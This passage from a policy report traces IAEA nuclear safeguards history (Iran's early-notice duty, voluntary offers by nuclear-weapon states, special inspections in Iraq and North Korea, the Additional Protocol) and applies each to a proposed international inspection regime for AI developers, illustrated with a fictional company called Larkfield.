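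Iran applied the code again under the 2015 nuclear deal but stopped in February 2021. According to the IAEA Director General's June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, Iran is now the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive agreement in operation that does not apply the code. Iran has announced several new reactors without sending the agency early design information for any of them.

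An enrichment plant at Isfahan shows how late notice can leave inspectors without basic information. Iran declared the plant to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning. In February 2026 the agency asked to examine the plant's design information, either on site or elsewhere, such as the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran. Iran answered that the plant had come under attack. According to a Reuters report carried by the Cyprus Mail, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026), the agency still did not know as of 13 November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. A plant's location is among the first things design information has to state, so inspectors would probably have known it before the war if Iran had declared the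 plant when it decided to build it.

The Board has kept to its 2007 position. On 10 June 2026 it voted by 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, for a resolution calling the modified code a legal obligation. The resolution also states that Iran cannot unilaterally amend or suspend its safeguards agreement (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). Iran has not complied. An early-notice rule can't reveal a plant that a government is determined to hide, but it makes hiding the plant a violation from the day the government decides to build, so finding the construction site is enough to show a breach.

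### An attachment for a fictional AI developer

Suppose a state has accepted an AI inspection agreement and is home to a developer called Larkfield. The company has a data centre with 20,000 H100 chips and a research office in another city. Under the earlier assumptions about chip speed and utilisation, the data centre could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about two weeks. The state and the inspecting body might agree on an attachment along these lines.

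| Entry | Draft terms | Nuclear precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware inventory | Serial number and position of every AI chip, with a list of servers and fast network switches; changes reported within three days | Yes, though nuclear deadlines are longer |
| Strategic points | Loading bay, repair store, server halls, power intake and outgoing network links | Yes |
| Training-run logs | Start, end, chips used, total FLOP and resulting model for each run; a schedule of planned runs above 10²⁵ FLOP; all kept for five years | Partial: operating records and schedules |
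| Remote queries | Evaluators may test any model above the threshold over a secure connection | None |
| Internal versions | The same access to unreleased versions, including any without the usual safeguards | None |
| Weights | Evaluators choose tests, Larkfield's staff run them inside the data centre, and only the results leave | Partial: sensitive drawings studied on the state's premises |
| Staff interviews | Engineers responsible for training, security and safety testing answer questions without a manager present | In the IAEA Statute and older agreements, but not among the inspection powers in INFCIRC/153 |
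| Excluded rooms | Legal, personnel and customer-support offices, none with a connection to the training system | Partial: nuclear attachments list the places inspectors may enter |
| Notice | 24 hours at the data centre, one week at the office, and some unannounced visits to the data centre | Yes |
| Inspectors' equipment | Cameras at the loading bay, seals on spare chips and a meter on the power supply | Yes for cameras and seals; partial for the meter |
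| Annual ceiling | 134 person-days at the data centre, and a separate fixed number at the office | Yes |

The hardware inventory is the easiest entry to carry over, and the itemised inventory report that Krawec proposes would fit it well. Inspectors could check a random sample of the 20,000 chips. If 200 chips, or 1 per cent, were missing, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. Two hundred H100s running for ninety days could deliver only about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the threshold, so this level of checking is reasonable for a single site. Larkfield's staff would have to open the servers, under the nuclear rule that inspectors do not operate the plant.

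The ceiling of 134 person-days comes from the plutonium formula, counting each thousand chips as one effective kilogram and leaving out the minimum for small plants. That conversion is arbitrary, and because the ceiling rises only with the square root of the number of chips, it may be too low for larger sites. A data centre with 100,000 chips would get 300 person-days, a little over twice as many, but inspectors would have to check about 1,500 chips, five times as many, to have the same chance of noticing 200 missing.

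The nuclear reporting deadlines are too long to be useful for training runs. A state has up to two months to report a change in its stock, and in two months Larkfield could complete four runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. The schedule of planned runs matters more than the monthly report, and it has a precedent, since states already tell the IAEA about a plant's expected operations. The log is harder to trust than a nuclear record because a finished run leaves no material for inspectors to weigh. The power meter would help, because a large run missing from the log would still have used electricity.

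Access to models departs furthest from nuclear practice, because an evaluator learns about a model mainly by running it, whereas nuclear inspectors observe and measure. The attachment would therefore have to give evaluators a right to use Larkfield's product and a daily allotment of computing, set so that testing does not displace the company's own work. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA pays for additional measurements that its inspectors request, which suggests that the inspecting body should pay for anything beyond the allotment.

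Nuclear inspectors can also take duplicate samples away. They can determine a batch's composition from a few grams of plutonium without taking the whole batch, but a copy of a model's weights would give them the whole model. The draft therefore keeps the weights in the data centre and lets only results out. Because Larkfield's staff would run the tests on their own company's model, the evaluators would have to watch them and include some tests for which the evaluators already know the correct results.

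Rockwood notes that the older item-specific agreements incorporate the Statute's right of access to people who work with safeguarded items. The inspection powers in INFCIRC/153 cover records, material, instruments and surveillance but do not mention interviews. An AI agreement should restore the right to interview staff, because much of what matters in a research office, such as why the company stopped a test early, may exist only in the memory of the people who were there.

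The research office also needs a different kind of list, one that names the few rooms inspectors may not enter. Strategic points work in a data centre because chips are bulky and have to pass through the loading bay. Researchers can move their work to another room by carrying a laptop, so a list of rooms open to inspectors would soon be out of date. The draft therefore opens the whole office except the named rooms. It bars those rooms from any connection to the training system, and an inspector can check for a connection at the wall socket.

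The draft bars inspection software from Larkfield's machines. Such software could record far more than a camera at the loading bay, but a flaw in it might let an intruder reach the weights. Nuclear practice offers no guidance on that risk. Larkfield would have a good case for refusing the software until independent engineers had tested it thoroughly.

Until the attachment was ready, the state could follow the nuclear default. Inspectors would have access to every place where the initial declaration lists chips, and evaluators could query models remotely, but nobody could install equipment or touch a running server. Larkfield would probably press its government to finish negotiating. The attachment should also expire after about two years, and the wider default access would then return. Data centres replace their chips far more often than fuel plants replace their machinery, and both sides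 must agree to any change. Without an expiry date, a developer happy with an outdated list could ask its government to stall.

The duty to give early notice belongs in the inspection agreement, not in these technical documents. A state would declare a new data centre when the company decides to build it, and a large training run when the company approves the budget. The agreement should also treat a breach of the subsidiary arrangements as a breach of the agreement, and bar either side from suspending the arrangements alone. If Iran's safeguards agreement had contained these clauses, Iran could still have refused to report, but the IAEA's legal adviser would have had no difficulty calling the refusal a breach.

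## Voluntary offers by nuclear-weapon states, and why they matter for the United States and China

The five nuclear-weapon states, which the NPT exempts from safeguards, have opened some civilian plants to the IAEA through voluntary offer agreements. Each state decides which plants inspectors may choose from. The United States and China could demand the same treatment in an AI treaty.

### A concession to foreign industry

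Nuclear-weapon states made these offers because West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries feared competition from foreign companies exempt from inspections. These countries also objected to the cost of inspections and the risk to trade secrets. According to von Baeckmann's *IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States* (1988), President Johnson responded on 2 December 1967 by promising to admit the IAEA to all American nuclear activities except those with "direct national security significance". Britain made a similar promise two days later.

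Britain and the United States waited until the IAEA had agreements with the main industrial countries. Their own agreements took effect in 1978 and 1980, respectively. France followed in 1981, the Soviet Union in 1985 and China in 1989, although France and China had not yet joined the NPT.

In *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, Secretary of State Colin Powell (2002) called the American offer critical to winning over countries such as Germany and Japan. Powell was seeking approval for a further agreement, so he had a reason to praise the first. But von Baeckmann, an IAEA adviser, also thought the offers had helped considerably, and cited West Germany's declaration on signing the NPT.

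### How an offer works

Under the American agreement, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, the United States gives the IAEA a list of civilian plants. The IAEA picks the ones it wants to inspect and uses the same procedures there as in countries without nuclear weapons. The United States may add or remove plants "as it deems appropriate". To remove a plant under inspection, it must normally give notice and report how much nuclear material is inside, but in exceptional circumstances it can do so without notice. It may also move material from an inspected plant to an unlisted one, such as a weapons factory, if it tells the IAEA beforehand.

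Inspectors in the United States therefore check a much weaker promise than inspectors in Japan. They verify that material has left the selected plants only as the agreement permits, but the agreement lets the United States remove material whenever it likes. The United States would break the agreement only by removing material secretly or obstructing the inspectors.

One clause does set a minimum for the material under inspection. The agreement suspends IAEA safeguards that the United States had accepted under other agreements. In return, the material inspected must always be at least equal in amount and composition to what those other agreements would have covered.

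China's agreement, in the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989), is looser. It covers only the plants that China designates, although China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the 1985 decision as placing "its civilian nuclear facilities" under safeguards. China must notify the IAEA when it withdraws material, but the text does not require advance notice. The IAEA can take the United States to arbitration over most disputes, but arbitration with China requires China's consent. Either side can end the Chinese agreement on six months' notice if, after consultations, it decides that the agreement no longer serves its purpose. The American agreement allows this only if the two sides have failed to agree on necessary changes.

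The United States has put more than 200 licensed plants on its list over the years, but the IAEA inspects only a few. Inspecting a reactor in a country that already has nuclear weapons is a poor use of a limited budget. According to von Baeckmann, the IAEA chose plants that fulfilled older safeguards obligations, used advanced technology or faced strong international competition. It also tried to rotate among similar plants to avoid burdening one company more than its rivals.

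In 1986 the IAEA spent about 900 man-days inspecting nine plants in four nuclear-weapon states and about 7,400 in the rest of the world, so the nuclear-weapon states received about 11 per cent of the inspection effort. Early planners had expected the IAEA to do between a fifth and a third of the work that full inspection of these countries would need, but it never reached that level.

### The five states compared

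The five states later added their own versions of the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and the right to make visits beyond ordinary inspections ("complementary access"). Foreign industry again influenced the outcome. *The IAEA Additional Protocol* (Hirsch 2004) reports that Belgium, Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain resisted a strong model text in the 1990s because it would not apply to the United States. President Clinton broke the deadlock by promising to apply the new measures in that country as fully as possible.

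*A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* (Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues, 2009) compared the texts article by article and found that the other four states gave less. The table combines its findings with von Baeckmann's account of the older agreements.

| State and start of agreement | What the offer covers | Right to withdraw | Inspected in 1986 | Additional Protocol |
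|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1980 | All civilian plants, with a national-security exception | Any plant or material, normally with advance notice | One fuel factory, two power reactors | Full model text plus a national-security exclusion; complementary access |
| United Kingdom, 1978 | All civilian material, with a national-security exception | Material, on notice | One enrichment plant, one used-fuel pond, one plutonium store | Reports on dealings with states without nuclear weapons; complementary access |
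| France, 1981 | Material that France designates | Material, on notice | One used-fuel pond | Similar to the British version, with fewer reports |
| Russia, 1985 | Listed power stations and research reactors | Material, on notice | One power reactor, one research reactor | Reports on dealings with states without nuclear weapons; no complementary access |
| China, 1989 | Plants that China designates | Any plant or material, on notification | None, as the agreement had not begun | Reports on dealings with states without nuclear weapons; no complementary access |

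Britain has since replaced both its safeguards agreement and its Additional Protocol because it left Euratom when it left the European Union. The new agreement (UK government, 2018) still covers all civilian material, "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only". The 2020 protocol also gives inspectors more scope to use their techniques, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2024).

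The Russian and Chinese protocols add little. Uribe and colleagues note that much of what the two states report about their nuclear trade duplicates what their trading partners already tell the IAEA. China's protocol also doesn't allow inspectors who doubt a Chinese report to check it in person.

The IAEA still inspects only a small number of plants. Uribe and colleagues name two American sites in 2009, one holding highly enriched uranium and the other weapons plutonium, and none in Russia. By 2018 the IAEA was inspecting selected plants in all five nuclear-weapon states. It found no sign that anyone had diverted the safeguarded material there, but that finding does not cover these countries' other nuclear material.

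Von Baeckmann conceded that such inspections do not directly help prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. But they gave the IAEA somewhere to train inspectors and try out methods. At the British enrichment plant, for example, it developed a quick test for whether pipes contained highly enriched uranium, which it could then use elsewhere.

### The American national-security exclusion

The American protocol lets the United States deny the IAEA access to activities with direct national security significance, or to places and information associated with them. The United States has "sole discretion" over when this applies, according to Powell's submission. In practice, the department responsible for the activity decides, subject to the president's authority. For example, the Defense Department would decide for a military laboratory. Uribe and colleagues note that the United States does not have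 to justify these decisions to the IAEA or other governments.

A department can use the exclusion to leave a site out of the US declaration, to refuse an IAEA request to visit an undeclared place, or to admit inspectors but forbid a particular method. Powell's submission stated in advance that the United States would not let inspectors at current or former weapons production sites take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of past nuclear work.

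The department can take the milder option of admitting inspectors under restrictions. Staff might cover equipment, log off computers or let only certain inspectors into part of a building. States without nuclear weapons can also restrict visits to protect commercial secrets, maintain safety or withhold information that would help someone build a weapon. Only the United States has a separate right to restrict them for national security.

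The exclusion also extends to private companies. Uribe and colleagues include contractor-owned sites whose defence work is critical to American military superiority.

### An AI treaty with the same exemption

A treaty copied from the NPT might define a class of leading AI states, perhaps those whose developers had trained a model above a certain size by a certain date. The United States and China would both qualify, and neither would have much reason to sign without that status. Inspectors would have full rights to inspect developers in France, Canada or Japan, but could inspect OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba only if their governments chose to list them. If the inspecting body divided its effort as the IAEA did in 1986, its staff would spend almost 90% of their time away from the most important developers.

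This exemption would do more harm in AI than it does in the nuclear system. NPT inspectors check whether other countries are making nuclear weapons, and the five exempt states are already known to have them. AI inspectors would need to learn what the most capable models can do and how well their developers protect them, and most of those models and developers are in the United States and China, which would both be exempt.

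A national-security exclusion would make the problem worse, because the case for keeping inspectors away from a model would be stronger the more dangerous the model was. In September 2026 the White House worried about foreign access to models that can find security flaws in computer systems. A department could easily decide that such a model has direct national security significance.

A voluntary offer would therefore have done little to resolve that dispute. If the United States had listed Anthropic for inspection, it could later have removed the company, and in exceptional circumstances it could have done so without advance notice. The inspecting body would at least have learnt of the removal from the US government rather than from press reports.

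Rotating inspections among AI developers would also work badly. The IAEA can inspect one of several similar reactors and learn something about the others, but there are few leading developers and their models differ. An evaluator who examined OpenAI one year and Anthropic the next would miss several models from each.

A voluntary offer could still help in developing inspection methods. Many proposed techniques for checking how a data centre has used its chips remain untested, and one American or Chinese site would be enough to start trials. That is a good reason to accept an offer, but the trials would not amount to inspection of the country's developers.

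### Equal duties, reciprocal inspection or a fixed minimum

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no privileged class of members. The United States and Russia had to declare their chemical weapons, destroy them and admit international inspectors, who also visit private chemical plants in the United States and China. An AI treaty on this model would cover the leading developers from the start, and that would give other countries the best reason to join.

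Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have all given up chemical weapons, but neither the United States nor China intends to give up advanced AI, so they might refuse to join an AI agreement modeled on it. Equal duties can also become unequal in practice, since an American law lets the president refuse an inspection under the convention that may threaten national security.

Smaller countries may also hesitate to accuse a powerful one. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), observe that states have not requested challenge inspections, which one treaty member can demand of another, when a great power backs the suspected state. They would have unusual computing activity trigger an AI inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This would help, provided the sensors detecting that activity worked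 and the host country still had to admit inspectors.

Washington and Beijing could instead inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their 1987 missile treaty. About thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked the trucks that left it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found that two-party treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. Reciprocal inspection is attractive because each government would learn about the rival it worries about most, and could answer a refusal by closing its own sites. The talks on AI that the two governments agreed to in September 2026 would be a natural place to propose such inspections.

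But the inspectors at Votkinsk could do much of their work at the gate, whereas an AI inspector would need to see training records and test models. Each government would let its main rival's officials into its most valuable laboratories, and might reasonably expect some of them to be spies. Other countries would learn only what the two governments chose to share, and a British evaluator, for example, would still need permission to test an American model.

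A voluntary offer with a fixed minimum would require less of both governments. The equivalence clause in the American nuclear agreement is a precedent. An AI version could require each state to keep, say, 80 per cent of its large-scale AI chips on the list, including at least one major site for each leading developer. A state could withdraw a site only if it added another with at least as much computing power. Both governments could keep their military sites closed, so they are more likely to sign this than either of the other two options.

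Its main weakness is that each state would choose what to leave out. If a country had a million chips with the power of Nvidia's H100, an 80 per cent minimum would let it keep 200,000 of them outside inspection. On the assumptions used earlier, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks. The minimum would therefore have to cover models as well as chips. Inspectors would have to be able to test any model that a company sold or released to the public, wherever it was trained. They would still be unable to test models that stayed inside the government.

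Whether other countries could obtain even this depends on how much the United States and China want a treaty. West Germany and Japan had leverage in 1967 because the United States wanted them to sign the NPT, and industrial countries had it again in the 1990s because the United States wanted a stronger protocol. In both cases the United States wanted them inspected, and they could refuse unless it accepted some inspection too. If the United States or China comes to fear AI development in other countries, those countries could make the same demand. Until then, the two leading states would lose very little by refusing to sign.

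## 1991–1993: undeclared sites in Iraq and North Korea, and the special inspection

A state can accept inspection of all its nuclear material and still hide a weapons programme. Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and IAEA inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, the inspectors learned that Iraqi scientists had been enriching uranium and separating plutonium in other buildings on the same site.

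### What the inspectors had missed

The inspectors made this discovery under UN Security Council Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire and gave them extensive access throughout Iraq. No safeguards agreement gave them such powers. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history from two American national laboratories, describes what they found.

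Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory at Tuwaitha. Elsewhere on the site it had built and run electromagnetic enrichment equipment and extracted plutonium from uranium it had secretly irradiated. It also had large undeclared plants around the country, including a uranium conversion plant at Al Jesira and an enrichment plant at Tarmiya.

Much of this broke Iraq's agreement, but a surprising amount did not. Under the 180-day rule, Iraq did not yet have to report three big plants that were still under construction. It had also produced more than 100 tonnes of uranium concentrate at Al Qaim, but this had not been processed to the stage where safeguards begin. Its factories for centrifuge parts held no nuclear material, so it did not have to report them.

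At least one government suspected Tarmiya before the war, and several were intercepting Iraq's purchases of centrifuge equipment in 1990, but none gave the IAEA evidence that pointed to a location. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that a tip about Tarmiya would have been enough to get inspectors in.

### Correct and complete declarations

A state's declaration is correct if everything on it is present in the stated amounts, and complete if the state has left nothing out. A material balance tests only correctness, because inspectors can account for all the material in a declared plant without learning anything about undeclared ones.

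INFCIRC/153 gives good grounds for checking both what a state declares and what it leaves out. Paragraph 2 covers "all" nuclear material in peaceful activities, and its drafters refused to limit inspections to what states reported. Under paragraph 19, the IAEA's Board can act when the agency cannot rule out diversion of material "required to be safeguarded", which includes material that the state should have declared but didn't. INFCIRC/153 also provides for inspections when a state's information is inadequate, which would make little sense if inspectors could look only for what the state had listed.

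The Agreement confines routine inspections to strategic points, but that limit doesn't remove the power to make other kinds of inspection. The opposing argument is that safeguards apply only "in accordance with the terms of the Agreement", which include that limit.

The agency had neglected completeness for mostly practical and political reasons. According to *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020), it saw no way to detect a programme with no links to declared plants, thought that states would never accept inspectors roaming their territory, and expected governments with intelligence services to report what they found. Iraq showed that the agency could not count on those governments.

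South Africa gave the agency a chance to check whether a cooperative government's declaration was complete. It joined the NPT in July 1991 after years of running enrichment plants outside safeguards. Inspectors asked about a nuclear test shaft in the Kalahari desert, which South Africa had hidden under a concrete pad, and about an abandoned building outside the fence of its main nuclear site. Their questions helped persuade the government to disclose in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. The government let inspectors visit any relevant place and interview former managers.

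In March 1995 the Board confirmed that safeguards should verify "the correctness and completeness of States' declarations".

### Who may demand a special inspection

Paragraph 73 of INFCIRC/153 allows the IAEA to carry out special inspections on two grounds. It may inspect to check a special report from the state, such as one about a suspected loss of material. It may also inspect when it considers that the state's information, including its explanations and the results of routine inspections, "is not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities". It does not have to show that anyone has diverted material. A special inspection can exceed the annual ceiling on routine inspection or go to places outside the agreed strategic points.

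In practice, the Director General makes the request. Under paragraph 77, the agency and the state must then consult at once, and inspectors get additional access "in agreement with the State". A state that disputes the need for this access can go to the Board or to arbitration, which could delay an inspection for months.

Under paragraph 18, if the Director General reports the matter and the Board decides that an action is "essential and urgent" to verify that material has not gone into weapons, the Board can call on the state to act immediately, without waiting for the dispute to be settled. A state can therefore contest the Director General's request, but it breaks its agreement if it defies the Board. Inspectors cannot enter by force in either case.

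On 25 February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the agency's right to make special inspections. In its proposal, the agency had stated that this right extended to undeclared places. The Board added that it expected such inspections "only … on rare occasions". Rosenthal and colleagues find this ambiguous, because the Board may have expected few violations or may have wanted to keep the power as a last resort.

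The Board's decision also left out intelligence from other governments, which the Director General, Hans Blix, had wanted to use. Germany and Belgium objected. The German representative insisted that Blix could use all available information, whatever its source, once his staff had assessed it.

### North Korea's two sites

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, and the country submitted its initial report on 4 May. The report listed the Radiochemical Laboratory, a plant at Yongbyon that could separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. North Korea claimed that it had separated plutonium there only once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods, and had obtained less than 100 grams.

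Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and wiped surfaces inside the plant for traces. The results pointed to several rounds of separation. The waste also did not match the plutonium. When Blix briefed the UN Security Council the following April, he compared the two to gloves from different pairs (IAEA, 1993). There had to be more plutonium and more waste somewhere, but the samples could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

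The waste was a better target for inspectors than the plutonium itself. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix told the Council that separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. At that rate, separating 8 kilograms, the IAEA's significant quantity, would leave about 1,600 cubic metres, almost two thirds of an Olympic swimming pool.

American satellite pictures showed two places at Yongbyon where North Korea might be keeping nuclear waste. Two IAEA officials had visited one of them, a building, in September 1992, and their hosts had told them it had a single storey, but pictures taken during construction showed a lower storey that landscaping had since hidden. At the other site, someone had covered the ground with earth, removed the road and planted trees.

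Blix first asked informally for a visit, which he thought North Korea would find easier to accept. When that failed, he formally requested a special inspection of both sites on 9 February 1993. North Korea replied that the sites were military and had nothing to do with nuclear work. The Board studied the satellite pictures in a closed session and on 25 February, without a vote, called on North Korea to respond urgently. On 10 March North Korea refused to receive inspectors, citing a military exercise in South Korea. Two days later it announced that it was leaving the NPT.

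North Korea was still bound by its safeguards agreement after the announcement, because such an agreement stays in force until withdrawal takes effect, three months after notice. On 18 March the Board declared access essential and urgent. On 1 April it found North Korea in breach and referred the case to the Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect, according to WISE, an anti-nuclear information service. The new inspections it agreed to in early 1994 covered only its seven declared installations and left out the two disputed sites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Agrees to Inspection of 7 Nuclear Sites*.

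The IAEA used an ordinary safeguards agreement to expose North Korea's false declaration within a year, but it could not get into the two sites. It also depended on already being at Yongbyon, because without samples from the declared plant, the satellite pictures would have shown little more than a building and some new trees.

### Why the agency has rarely used the power

The IAEA had invoked special inspections only twice by June 2011, for North Korea and Romania, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*. Romania's government itself requested the 1992 inspection to clarify what its predecessor had done.

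Syria seemed an obvious candidate for a special inspection. Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in September 2007, and by the end of October large-scale clearing had removed or hidden its remains, the IAEA (2011) reported. Syria said the building had been a non-nuclear military installation. It let inspectors visit in June 2008, but according to Nuclear Engineering International it kept them out of three other places that the IAEA linked to the site.

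The United States urged Yukiya Amano, by then Director General, to request a special inspection, but he did not (Carnegie Endowment, 2011). The agency concluded from the evidence it had that the building was very likely a reactor, and in June 2011 the Board referred Syria to the Security Council. Bruno Pellaud, a former head of IAEA safeguards, thought that a Syrian refusal of a special inspection "would have lent much more substance to the referral".

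Pellaud had a point, because a refusal is itself evidence the Board can use. But Amano's caution was understandable. Inspectors might have found nothing at a site Syria had cleared years before, and Syria could have presented that as proof of innocence. Amano also could not count on a united Board. Russia and China voted against the referral, and the Carnegie Endowment noted that many non-aligned countries no longer trusted the agency's staff on verification.

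Special inspections are also harder to request because they are rare. After North Korea, any request looks like an accusation, so a Director General has reason to wait for a compelling case, which gives the suspected state more time to remove evidence. Many disputes never reach the point of a special inspection. The Washington Institute points out that South Korea and Libya gave the agency the access it needed without one. The Additional Protocol has since given inspectors a less confrontational way to visit undeclared places.

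### Programme 93+2

In 1993 the IAEA started a reform programme called "93+2", which it planned to finish in two years, in time for the 1995 NPT conference. The agency divided the proposed measures into those that existing agreements allowed and those that needed new consent from each state. The table applies this division to some of the gaps that Iraq had exposed.

| Gap in Iraq | Remedy | New legal authority needed? |
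|---|---|---|
| Secret work close to declared buildings | Environmental samples from the declared buildings | No |
| Secret work close to declared buildings | Access to every building on the site | Yes |
| No duty to report a plant until 180 days before material arrived | Design information as soon as the state decides to build | No |
| No full reporting of uranium concentrate | Reports on uranium from the mine onwards | Yes |
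| No reports on factories without nuclear material | Information on makers of important nuclear equipment | Yes |

The IAEA's lawyers based environmental sampling on paragraph 74 of INFCIRC/153, which lets inspectors use "other objective methods which have been demonstrated to be technically feasible". The agency ran field trials in 12 countries to show that sampling worked, and in 1995 the Board accepted its use wherever inspectors already had access. Paragraph 74 did not give inspectors the right to enter new places to take samples.

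Some measures might have taken effect sooner if the Board had reinterpreted the agreements. The IAEA's staff advised caution, because a safeguards agreement has two parties and neither can decide alone what it means. They also warned against relying on states' voluntary permission, because a state could withdraw it.

### Evidence of an undeclared training run

Suppose AI evaluators suspect that Larkfield, the fictional developer with 20,000 H100 chips, has left a two-week training run of 10²⁵ FLOP out of its log. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the run would use nearly 10 gigawatt-hours of electricity, about a sixth of what the site could use in ninety days. The inspectors' power meter would easily record this.

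Larkfield could reply that the chips were using that power to serve customers. The meter reading would therefore justify a question but not yet a demand for entry. Inspectors would have a stronger case if, as at Yongbyon, they found another record that contradicted the company's account. For example, traffic on the outgoing network links might be too low for that many customers, or Larkfield might release a model that no run in its log could have produced.

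Inspectors would have no meter at an undeclared AI site. Their evidence might be chips missing from the inventory, satellite pictures of a new building with heavy cooling equipment, or an employee's testimony. It might also come from a rival government, which could invent a suspicion to get inspectors into a competitor's laboratory. The inspecting body should accept information from anyone, as Germany wanted in 1992, but confirm part of it independently before demanding entry.

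The standard of proof should be as low as in paragraph 73, so that inspectors need to show only that the records are inconsistent. Developers would fear, with some reason, that inspectors would use this power to search for unrelated problems, so the demand should cover only what could explain the discrepancy, such as the logs for certain weeks and the servers in one hall.

Speed matters more in inspecting an AI developer than it did in North Korea, because a training run leaves nothing like the 1,600 cubic metres of waste there. An engineer can delete logs in minutes and carry the weights out on a few drives. The Board found North Korea in breach 51 days after Blix's formal request, and in that time Larkfield could finish three more runs of the same size. An AI agreement should require a developer to preserve its logs and storage as soon as it receives a question, and should treat their destruction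 as a refusal.

### Authorising the demand and punishing refusal

The head of the inspecting body should be able to demand a special inspection without waiting for a vote. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. That rule would suit AI, because the United States and China would probably both sit on the governing board and neither could block an inspection with a few allies. They might reject a treaty for the same reason, but letting the home state's own evaluators accompany the inspectors could make the rule easier to accept.

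To deter developers from refusing inspections, an AI agreement could build on paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, which lets the IAEA Board act without proof of diversion. If Larkfield or its government kept inspectors out, the other members would presume that the run had taken place. They would bar Larkfield's new models from their markets and stop deliveries of AI chips until inspectors had finished. These penalties should start automatically, because a board that has to vote on them may split, as the IAEA Board did over Syria.

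A company that sells abroad and imports its chips would have strong reasons to admit inspectors. A government that trained a model for its own use on domestic chips would have much less to lose and could refuse, as North Korea did.

Larkfield's government might also claim that the servers were military. Blix told the Security Council that the presence of military objects does not "immunize" a site when there is evidence of nuclear activity. His argument would be harder to make under an AI treaty that excluded military computing, because a government could transfer a suspect data centre to its defence ministry after the first question arrived. The treaty should therefore fix the site's status on the day the question is sent, and keep the duty to admit inspectors in force for any run that began before a state gave notice of withdrawal.

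## 1997: the Additional Protocol, clause by clause

The Additional Protocol gives the IAEA powers that the agency's lawyers could not find in existing safeguards agreements. A state that concludes an additional protocol must declare research, uranium and equipment that it previously did not have to disclose. It must also admit inspectors at short notice to places outside the strategic points of its declared plants. The protocol uses the term "complementary access" for these visits, rather than "inspections".

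### The bargaining in Committee 24

The IAEA's staff wrote the first three drafts of the protocol. The IAEA told its 1997 General Conference that the third took account of written comments from governments. In June 1996 the Board created Committee 24 to turn the third draft into a model text. Between July 1996 and April 1997 the committee worked through three more drafts by its chairman. The Board approved the result without change on 15 May 1997, and the IAEA published it as INFCIRC/540. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010) reconstruct the bargaining in the second volume of *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, mostly from summary records, which leave out the private talks on difficult points.

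Delegates argued most about what grounds inspectors should need to request access. The staff's drafts listed places inspectors could go but gave almost no grounds for going. Japan proposed allowing access only to resolve a question about the state's declaration or an inconsistency in it. Egypt, Brazil, Argentina, Belgium and Cuba wanted much the same, and Brazil had earlier asked that the inconsistency be "significant". Australia, Sweden, Greece, New Zealand and Denmark thought this too narrow. The United States argued that inspectors on nuclear sites needed largely unrestricted access to make sure no building hid covert work. The experience in Iraq supported the American case, since under Japan's rule inspectors at Tuwaitha would have had to notice an inconsistency before they could enter another building.

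The committee settled on two standards. On nuclear sites, and wherever else a state declares nuclear material, inspectors can choose places to visit without suspecting anything. Elsewhere, they need a question or an inconsistency to resolve. Rosenthal and his co-authors think governments accepted this partly because they already regulated their nuclear sites, while most of the other places belonged to private businesses.

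Those businesses raised a constitutional problem. Many had no nuclear licence, and governments doubted that they could force the owners to admit foreign officials. Governments also disliked having to pass new laws for companies that handled no nuclear material. The committee therefore agreed that a state that might lack the legal power to open a place could instead make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the agency by other means. This wording let governments with strong protections for private property sign, but it also gives a government that simply doesn't want inspectors a respectable excuse to keep them out.

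Concern about protecting industrial secrets influenced the whole text. According to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, states wanted stronger safeguards without undue interference in legitimate business. So they kept the declarations general, limited what inspectors may do at each type of place, and allowed a state to restrict visits that might expose secrets.

Cuba, India and Pakistan had only item-specific agreements, and about three quarters of their combined statements objected in some way to applying the protocol to states like themselves. The committee kept such states within the model's scope but left them free to decline. A state with a comprehensive agreement that wants a protocol must accept every measure in the model, while nuclear-weapon states can choose which measures to accept.

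### What a state must declare

*Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), a collection of the basic documents, contains the model text. Individual protocols follow the model closely. Japan's protocol, set out in the IAEA's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement*, repeats the operative articles almost word for word.

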